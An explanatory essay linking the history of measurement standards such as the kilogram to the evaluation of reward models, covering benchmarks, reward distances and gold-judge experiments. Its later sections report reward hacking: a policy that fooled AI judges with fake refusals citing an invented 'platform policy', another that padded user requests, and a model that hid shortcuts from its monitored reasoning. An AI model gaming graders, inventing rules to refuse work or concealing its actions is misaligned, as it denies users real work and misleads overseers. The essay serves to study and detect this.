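Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, agrees with Chang about the history but not about truth. He argues that two features of successful measurement would be impossible unless the world helped determine the results. The first is convergence between methods that rest on different assumptions. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value by measuring the electric charge on oil drops,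 where the jiggling Perrin used as evidence interfered with the measurement. Both assumed that matter is made of particles, so their agreement does not prove that it is, but neither assumed a value for the constant.

The second feature is precision, which for Isaac means getting nearly the same number when a measurement is repeated. Scientists can protect a classification from awkward cases by redrawing its boundaries, as they might with the definition of a planet, but they can't redraw the distance between 354 and 360.5, which was settled before anyone used numbers for temperature. They can only shrink such a gap by finding something that stays stable when they measure it.

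Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal *fixed points*, such as the boiling point of water, and the distances between them. These can survive even a complete change in scientists' theory of what temperature is. His argument relies more on convergence than on precision, since even a thermometer stuck at 20 is precise. Convergence is good evidence only to the extent that the methods make different assumptions.

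### The cylinder that defined the kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of the international prototype, a cylinder of platinum and iridium stored near Paris by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, recounts that officials chose this cylinder because its mass matched that of an older platinum kilogram. By 1939 BIPM had found that the older one had lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years. (A microgram is a billionth of a kilogram.)

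BIPM made copies of the prototype kilogram, kept some and sent others to member countries. It compared them with the prototype between 1988 and 1992. Six of the seven copies it was watching most closely, and 22 of the other 27, had gained mass relative to the prototype since their first calibration. Most of the six had gained about 50 micrograms over a century.

A balance shows only the difference between two masses. If a copy has changed by c and the prototype by p, weighing them against each other reveals only c − p. The result would be 50 micrograms if the copy had gained 50, if the prototype had lost 50, or if both had lost mass and the prototype had lost 50 more. Adding the same amount to every change doesn't affect the differences, just as adding 5 to every score doesn't affect a reward model's predictions.

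They could therefore conclude that some of the cylinders had changed, but not which ones. In *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1993), CIPM, the committee that supervises BIPM, acknowledged the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" about long-term stability from these results. A loss of mass by the prototype would explain dozens of apparent gains at once, but the copies were made of the same alloy and might all have gained mass for the same reason. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either change and could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together.

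The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so it would have been a contradiction to say that it had changed. Metrologists could still say that the prototype had lost some of its metal, and they raised that possibility as early as 1939.

BIPM later discovered a shared drift in another set of cylinders, its working standards. After 1992 it put the prototype away and relied on these standards, which it checked against one another. When BIPM took the prototype out again in 2014, every working standard had lost mass relative to it, by between 18 and 88 micrograms, and BIPM's unit of mass was off by 35 micrograms (Stock 2015, *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*). BIPM had noticed the working standards drifting apart but had missed the drift they had in common. The ones it used most often had lost the most, so wear was the likely cause. The six official copies,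 which had stayed in storage, had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the prototype.

BIPM then changed how it used its working standards. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, describe a scheme in which BIPM uses three cylinders once every five years, three once a year and six routinely. If handling wears the metal away, the cylinders used most will now drift from the others, so they no longer all share the same error.

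### Replacing the definition

To find out whether the whole collection was drifting, metrologists needed a way to measure mass that did not depend on a metal cylinder, and they developed two. One, the Kibble balance, compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that scientists can relate to the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics. The other calculates the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the masses of its atoms.

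Metrologists used the old kilogram to measure the Planck constant, then fixed the measured value and used it to define the new kilogram, so the two units were indistinguishable at the moment of change. This is an unusually pure case of epistemic iteration, because metrologists used the suspect standard to set the value of its replacement. Stock lists conditions that an advisory committee set out in 2013. At least three independent experiments, using both methods, had to give consistent results with an uncertainty of no more than 50 parts in a billion, and at least one had to have an uncertainty below 20 parts in a billion.

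The new definition took effect on 20 May 2019. Until then, the prototype's mass was exact and the Planck constant was uncertain by 10 parts in a billion. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) explains that the uncertainty moved to the prototype, whose mass now has to be measured. If the value chosen for the Planck constant was slightly wrong, experiments will show that the prototype is not exactly one kilogram.

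Measurements by the new methods have begun to suggest that the prototype is slightly lighter than one kilogram. Its official value since March 2026 is 12 micrograms below one kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so its mass might still be exactly one kilogram. Before 2019, saying that the prototype was lighter than a kilogram would have been a contradiction, because its mass defined the unit. The result also doesn't show whether its mass changed between 1889 and 1992, because nobody weighed it by the new methods then.

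The new methods do not agree perfectly either. In the comparison that began in 2021, the two laboratories with the smallest stated uncertainties, one in Canada and one in Germany, differed by 50 micrograms, about as much as the drift that had first caused concern. In the next comparison they differed by 28 micrograms. Laboratories therefore use an agreed consensus value, which they update after each comparison. Stock and Davidson report that the latest average was 14.9 micrograms below one kilogram, but a rule written in advance normally limits each change to 5 micrograms, so the official value moved only from 7 to 12 micrograms below. The evidence against the old standard came from different sources with different errors. Metrologists wrote down their conditions beforehand, but they allowed the consensus value to be revised by a known procedure.

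### What carries over to graders

A developer can run Regnault's test on reward models by training several of them on the same recorded choices and varying only things that should not matter, such as the random seed. Each model scores the same pairs of answers. Since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, the developer compares the gaps within each pair. If one model scores answer A two points above answer B and another scores B one point above A, at least one of them is wrong.

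Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed closely at 150°C but poorly at 350°C, so someone who tested them only at moderate temperatures would have trusted them too much at high ones. By the same reasoning, a developer should compare reward models on answers unlike those in the training data, where the models have had less chance to learn the same thing.

But reward models trained on the same choices can agree because they share errors, as BIPM's working standards did. Suppose one model gives the gap between two answers as q + s + e₁, where q is the real difference in quality, s is an error that all the models learned from the contractors, and e₁ is that model's own error. A second model gives q + s + e₂. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, so comparing the models doesn't reveal s. Averaging the scores of a hundred such models would reduce their individual errors but not s.

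BIPM responded by varying the suspected cause. Similarly, a developer who suspects that hurried contractors mistook confidence for accuracy could train one reward model on their choices and another on the choices of people who had time to check the facts. If the suspicion is right, the two models should disagree most about confident answers that are false. This method can only test causes that someone has thought of.

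The quality of an answer may also lack a single correct value, which Regnault could assume for temperature. If two reward models learn from people with different tastes in poetry and rank two poems differently, neither is necessarily mistaken. Their disagreement would still be a reason to criticise a company that treated either ranking as the only correct one.

Metrologists could replace a drifting collection of cylinders because the laws of physics connect mass to electricity and to atoms. No known law connects the quality of a condolence message to anything an instrument can measure. But measurement does not always need laws as exact as those of physics. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that tests of people's sense of smell count as measurements, and that researchers improve them through epistemic iteration too. Those tests are connected to something outside themselves,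 because researchers have linked a declining sense of smell to neurodegenerative disease. Some answers also have outside connections. A program runs or crashes, and medical advice helps the patient or does not, but the only way to check a poem may be to ask more readers.

Isaac's fixed points could exist even there, but they would be facts about the readers. If 73% of a population would choose poem A over poem B, then a direct poll and reward models built from separate samples of that population could all converge on 73%. The developer could not change that figure by redefining terms, but the figure would not establish which poem was better.

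## Scoring a reward model on a fixed set of examples

A developer can test a reward model by gathering some answers, deciding which ones are better before looking at the model's scores, and then counting how often the scores agree. The collection is an *audit set*, and a verdict that the developer treats as correct is a *gold label*. This test comes closer than any other to an independent standard fixed in advance, because the verdicts don't come from the reward model and nobody changes them during the test.

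If the reward model gives the answer labelled better the higher score in 80 pairs out of 100, its accuracy is 80%, and anyone with the same audit set can repeat the count. How much that 80% means depends on who decided the labels and whether the answers resemble those the reward model will score in training.

### What RewardBench 2 contains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to RewardBench, until then the most widely used test of this kind. About 70% of the new test's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. Earlier tests mostly borrowed prompts from the benchmarks that developers use to evaluate finished chatbots, so the overlap could have explained any success in predicting results on those benchmarks.

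In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the good one highest. The researchers made the labels differently in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer good | How the researchers settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule, and people checked that obeying it had not spoiled the answer |
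| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the right result | A majority vote among models' answers, then people checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or helps as a written policy requires | A language model applied rubrics, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | The bad answers respond to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The researchers wrote and checked the items by hand |

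The Ties domain includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between two correct answers, such as red and green, since a large gap there would teach a policy to favour one correct answer arbitrarily.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Part of that drop comes from having to choose among four answers instead of two, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Suppose a reward model ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 0.9³ of the time, or 73%, so its score will drop 17 points even if the individual comparisons are no harder.

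The best model in the original results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, where the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%. With 160 prompts, the standard error of a score near 66% is √(0.66 × 0.34/160), or about 3.7 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so one prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one from the Focus domain.

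In the factuality domain, some of the bad answers came from models answering normally and others from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A policy in training makes natural errors, so an audit set made up entirely of planted ones would overstate how well a reward model detects the policy's errors.

### From test scores to trained policies

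Developers want a test score mainly because it takes less compute than training a policy on every candidate reward model. To see whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, could substitute for measuring a reward model in use, Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven existing exams, then had 113 reward models pick the best answer. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

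The results were different when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine exams before this training. Nine of the reward models were built from Tulu models and had learned from similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the policies they produced all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from a reward model that had scored only 55.6. The test did identify very bad reward models. One that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1, and training with it lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

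Three other reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares an ancestor with the Tulu models but went through different post-training. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at picking from 16 answers. But the policies trained on them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4, and the 54.5 came from the reward model with the highest score, 72.9. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench 2 rank would have lost nearly all the benefit of training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's family, instead of using that reward model itself.

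They did not establish why family matters so much, but they found that a reward model tends to rank text from its own base model a little higher than other reward models do. Partly for this reason, they drew the answers in the audit set from 20 different models. Answers from a single family could have favoured the reward models descended from it.

An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used people's votes to check whether test scores predict the results of training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which comprise 12 metrics calculated for each reward model from two collections. The paper took the first, 16,038 pairs of answers, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The second contains 2,555 prompts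 with checkable solutions, each with 32 answers from the same model.

The researchers then used nine reward models to select training examples, each for its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every prompt, each reward model scored the same 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected answer. The researchers trained each copy on its pairs with Direct Preference Optimization and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

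Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how well the trained policies did. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which measured whether a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots in the same order as the voters had, barely predicted policy performance. One possible reason is that an overall ranking averages many verdicts about each chatbot, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel, whereas in training the policy learns from each mistaken verdict. Gehrmann notes that researchers who test automatic measures of translation quality had long distinguished ranking systems from ranking individual translations, because a measure can do the first well and the second badly.

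A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average did. With accuracy as the metric, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when the researchers used scores near the bottom of each model's range. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. If so, a leaderboard that averages across domains hides the low scores that a developer most needs to see.

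Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench, but four of the nine policies trained with them did no better in the votes than the untrained Llama model. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, came last. Among the chosen models, a higher RewardBench score went with slightly worse policies.

These findings rest on nine reward models, one starting policy and one training method. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, but a standard calculation with nine data points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. They compared many combinations of metrics and categories, so the best one will look better than it is. The gold labels and the final votes also came from visitors to the same website, so the test may predict what those visitors like without predicting whether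 the answers are accurate.

A gold label that records one person's vote also limits how high accuracy can go. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a reward model that always identifies the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time. The best grader in the study, a group of model judges, reached 68.6%. Nobody can say how many of the remaining 31.4% were mistakes unless they know how often voters disagree.

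### Users who want different things

Voters sometimes disagree because they want different things, so not all disagreement is noise. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the gold label depends on the user. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person, with criteria drawn from what that person had said they needed. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the criteria and another that avoided them.

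Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the personal criteria and gave the rejected ones about 1.5. They rated both kinds fairly high for general quality, but rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, so the test partly measures general quality.

No grader scored above 75.94% in any of the three subject areas. When the researchers gave one model the user's criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with the criteria. By default, however, the graders saw nothing about the user. Two people might ask the same question, one wanting practical steps and the other wanting the history. A reward model that sees only the question and the answers must rank the same answer first for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. A low score under these conditions is hardly evidence that the reward model judged badly.

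Giving reward models the user's past questions lowered their accuracy. A separate model that turned those questions into a list of likely criteria usually restored it. Ma and colleagues also ranked six reward models by their test scores and by how well the resulting policies performed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than the correlations for two older tests of personal preference, but too weak to guide the choice of a reward model. The reward model with the lowest test score came second in both best-of-16 selection and training.

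### Distances between reward functions

Accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, but not the sizes of the gaps between scores. A developer who has a complete reference reward, a function that gives the correct score for anything the policy might do, can compare the learned reward with it directly. But subtracting one set of scores from the other won't work, because some differences don't affect what a policy should do.

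Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, identify two such differences. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which matters for tasks with many steps. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching its charger. A second reward function adds a bonus for every move towards the charger and an equal penalty for every move away. Formally,

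R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In the sum of discounted rewards along an endless route, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, so shaping changes the total by the same amount for every route from that start. In the simplest case, a chatbot gives one answer and stops, and shaping only adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt.

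The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes both differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that cancels any shaping. For single answers, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

The table shows three imaginary reward models that score three answers to each of two prompts:

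| | Reference | Stretched | Swapped | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 14, 12, 10 | 2, 1, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Correlation ρ | – | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| EPIC distance | – | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The stretched model's distance is 0, although its numbers are furthest from the reference. Subtracting the averages leaves 2, 0, −2 for each prompt, which is twice the reference's 1, 0, −1. The swapped model's numbers are never off by more than 1, but it chooses the wrong answer to the second prompt.

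The exaggerated model orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But suppose one policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time. Under the reference scores, the first policy averages 1 and the second 0.8. Under the exaggerated scores, they average 1 and 4, so someone using those scores to choose between the two policies would pick the worse one.

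Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If R is the reference, the *regret* is how much reward, measured by R, a developer loses by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for R. It is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the reference rewards. The number K depends on the test data. It must be large enough that K times the frequency of any event in the data is at least the frequency of that event under either of the two best policies. If the trained policy gives some answer 90% of the time and that answer makes up one millionth of the test data, K is at least 900,000 and the bound promises nothing useful.

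Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to show that a bad reward model can look accurate on a fixed set of examples. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. On an expert's movements, which never went near that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005. On random movements it was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 of a reward model learned from preferences. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, worse than the −5.6 of the policy trained on the learned model. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 only on a mixture of expert and random movements, which sometimes reached the spot.

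*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 1 in each state is treated the same as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. A STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

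If switching from one policy to another does not lower the average learned reward, STARC guarantees that the average true reward falls by at most U · (range) · d. Here d is the STARC distance between the two rewards, U is a constant for the environment, and the range is the gap between the best and worst policies' true averages. If U · d is 0.05 and the true averages range from 0 to 100, such a switch lowers the true average by at most 5 points. This holds for any two policies, while Gleave and colleagues' theorem covers only the best ones. Conversely, a large distance guarantees that some switch that does not lower the learned average would substantially lower the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC gives no upper bound relative to the range of true averages.

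In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But in a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0 because of sampling noise, though the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

The theory behind these distances assumes that training maximises reward alone. Training usually also penalises differences from the starting model, and the scale of the scores then affects the result, so two reward models at distance zero can still produce different chatbots.

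The larger obstacle is the reference reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. Researchers still need one to evaluate methods for learning rewards. For example, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, measured how similarly a learned reward and a known true one ranked 500 sequences of events. They had a true reward because they worked on set tasks, such as controlling lockdowns in a pandemic, but nobody has one for messages of condolence.

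Gleave and colleagues suggest using a substitute for the true reward, such as a reward model trained on a very large set of human choices. If the substitute is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new reward model is within 0.05 of the substitute, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. This bound still requires a justification for the 0.10. Gleave and colleagues also propose grouping reward models produced by different methods, arguing that a large group is more likely to be right. That helps only if the methods do not share errors.

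### Where the gold labels get their authority

A company whose reward model does badly on a benchmark can ask why it should trust the benchmark's labels more than the model's scores. In RewardBench 2, the reply depends on the domain. A program can confirm that an answer doesn't contain the letter u. One mathematics item asks about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and three of the answers call it obtuse. Anyone who knows that an obtuse angle is larger than 90° can see that those answers are wrong.

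The safety labels, by contrast, depend on a policy about which requests to refuse. In one example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the gold label goes to the refusal. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which developers disagree, but a company that thinks adults should get this information, with a warning about infection, could still reject the label without making a factual mistake. A reward model that fails this item has departed from a policy, so the criticism is only as strong as the reasons for that policy.

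The factuality labels come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers kept an item only if both models agreed about it, which removed around 30%, and checked some of the rest themselves. Filtering by agreement preserves any mistake the two models share, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and the models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two models with that accuracy would agree on about 60% of summaries if their mistakes were independent. But the two most capable ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89%, more often than the human raters agreed with one another (73%). Some of the human labels were probably wrong, so the models may have been right together in some cases, but their verdicts were still far from independent.

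Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on 270,000 choices made by GPT-4o, and other models on a separate collection called Skywork. For each of the five smaller base models, the version trained on GPT-4o's choices scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than the version trained on Skywork. It may have learned to recognise facts, or it may have learned GPT-4o's opinions. Either could explain the higher scores, because GPT-4o also helped label the test. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check a sample of the labels against reference works.

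Gehrmann thinks such problems persist partly because the people who build reward models and the people who build measures of text quality seldom read one another's work. Citations from one field to the other make up less than 10% of the total. Both fields have separately found that their graders can reward style, length or a confident tone instead of substance. Researchers also miss solutions from the other field. Gehrmann tested a small, three-year-old translation metric on a set of difficult translation comparisons published by reward-model researchers. The metric scored 86% on translations from English to Chinese, compared with 80% for the best large language model, but it did much worse on translations into English.

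Psychologists who test intelligence or personality cannot check a score directly against the quality it is meant to measure. They have long asked instead about *construct validity*, which is how far the score supports claims about that quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Where the papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

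Evidence about construct validity includes whether a benchmark's scores predict performance in real settings and whether they agree with scores from similar tests. RewardBench 2 scores predict performance well for best-of-16 selection but much less well for training. Across 17 reward models, they had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with four other measures. But all five measures gave high scores to the Llama-based reward models that trained Tulu policies badly.

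A test can also leave out something important about the quality it measures. In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, the bad answers miss the point of the question. A reward model could pass every item by detecting which answer is off topic, and still score a cheerful list of grieving tips above a plain message of condolence, because both are on topic. The result would be accurate for the items in RewardBench 2 but would not address the engineer's complaint. This happens largely because the items were chosen to have labels few people would dispute, and the hardest questions of quality are the ones on which people disagree.

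Gold labels provide a standard that is fixed in advance, at least until the next version. This makes two developers' results comparable, but it also lets developers tune their models to the test. Malik and colleagues found that other developers' reward models followed the expected relationship between the old and new tests less closely than their own did, and took this as a possible sign that some of those developers had tuned their models to the old test. Frick and colleagues can replace their votes with new ones from the same website, which makes such tuning harder but means that scores from different years are no longer measured against the same standard.

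Even a secret audit set with perfect labels would have the weakness that Mirage exposed. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can guarantee a learned reward's accuracy only on data like its own. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be an answer that nobody thought to include in the test set.

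## Testing a reward model by optimising against it

Suppose a developer audits two reward models on three answers to a prompt. Both score the answers 0, 1 and 2, in the right order. The starting model gives a fourth answer as often as each of these three, but that answer is not in the audit set. One reward model gives it a score of 4 and the other gives it −1.

Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies each answer's original odds by exp(score/β). With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the two policies give the answers this often:

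| | Audited, score 0 | Audited, score 1 | Audited, score 2 | Unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the fourth answer 4 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 11.2% | 83.1% |
| Reward model that scores the fourth answer −1 | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

Accuracy, correlation and every other statistic calculated from the three audited answers are the same for both reward models. Yet the policy optimised against the first gives the unaudited answer five times out of six, while the policy optimised against the second hardly ever does. The first reward model is dangerous if that answer is terrible, but the second is the faulty one if it is the best of the four.

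The developer could add the fourth answer to the audit set, but a language model can write far more answers than anyone could list. Sampling from the starting model helps only with answers that the model gives fairly often. Suppose it gives one answer once in a million samples, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points above all the others. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, so the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time. A sample of 10,000 answers from the starting model would have about a 1% chance of including it.

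Training a policy against a reward model searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, including bad ones. A developer can run this search deliberately and then examine what the policy writes. Best-of-N selection does a similar search with less compute. With either method, the developer needs some way to judge answers that nobody has seen before.

### A stronger grader in place of the truth

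People could judge the policy's answers, but following a policy through training takes thousands of verdicts. Researchers therefore often use a *gold grader*, a strong grader whose verdicts they treat as the truth for the length of an experiment. They train a weaker grader on the gold grader's labels, then train a policy against the weaker grader. Throughout that training, they also score the policy's answers with the gold grader. If the policy over-optimises, the weaker grader's scores rise while the gold grader's fall.

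Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) and saw that pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each smaller judge for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

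Policies hacked the reward when trained against the judges that scored immediately. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

Policies trained against some of the reasoning judges did very well with both graders. Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues had measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, using a statistic that is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. This was an ordinary audit, and it did not predict which judges would train well:

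| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Result according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores immediately | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion parameters, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
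| 8 billion parameters, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking. Two judges that differed by only a tenth of a point led to opposite results.

### A policy that fooled the gold judge

Liu and colleagues then read 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them. In one example, a user had asked for at least 350 words about which personal habits to change to become successful. The policy produced a refusal, which stated that "platform policy" did not allow it to write text. After the refusal came a line that made the response appear to end there, a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained, and an invented rule prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for.

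The gold judge gave these refusals high scores. Its instructions already included a rule against answers designed to manipulate the score, because the researchers had seen such answers in preliminary runs. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. In Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, a judge (here GPT-4.1) compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The refusing policy, built from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3 on both. This policy added requirements to the user's request and then met them, and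 GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, both OpenAI models, turned out to share a weakness, so their agreement was not strong confirmation, even though GPT-4.1 was given different prompts and used a different form of grading. People found this weakness by reading the answers, which anyone expecting an essay could see were useless.

Errors shared between graders probably also explain why learning from the gold judge's reasoning had such a large effect. A judge that imitates only the gold judge's scores has weaknesses of its own, and a policy that exploits them gets low scores from the gold judge. If the judge also learns to reason like the gold judge, it may pick up the gold judge's weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those will get high scores from both. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding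 that the high gold scores depended on access to that reasoning. If it is correct, the training that helped the small judges imitate the gold judge also made the gold judge less useful for detecting their errors.

The experiment defined a good answer as one that the gold judge scored highly, so the refusals counted as very good answers. The researchers still called them adversarial, which means they were using a standard that wasn't part of the design. Comparing a weaker judge with a gold judge can show where the weaker one has drifted, but when the two agree, someone still has to read the answers to check whether they are good.

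### Repairing one bias and creating another

When developers find that a reward model favours long answers, they usually correct the fault and carry on. Lamparth and colleagues studied how such a correction affects the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a widely used reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8).

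As λ rose from 0 to 8, the repair shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no options to choose from, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative. The chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

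Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which reducing one bias leads the policy to exploit another. Dropping caveats and hedges makes answers shorter, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out the facts, so the experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss.

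Other features may shift for similar reasons. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although in the training experiment the researchers found no significant change in how often the policy gave way to users.

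*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar effect in one of Google's training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

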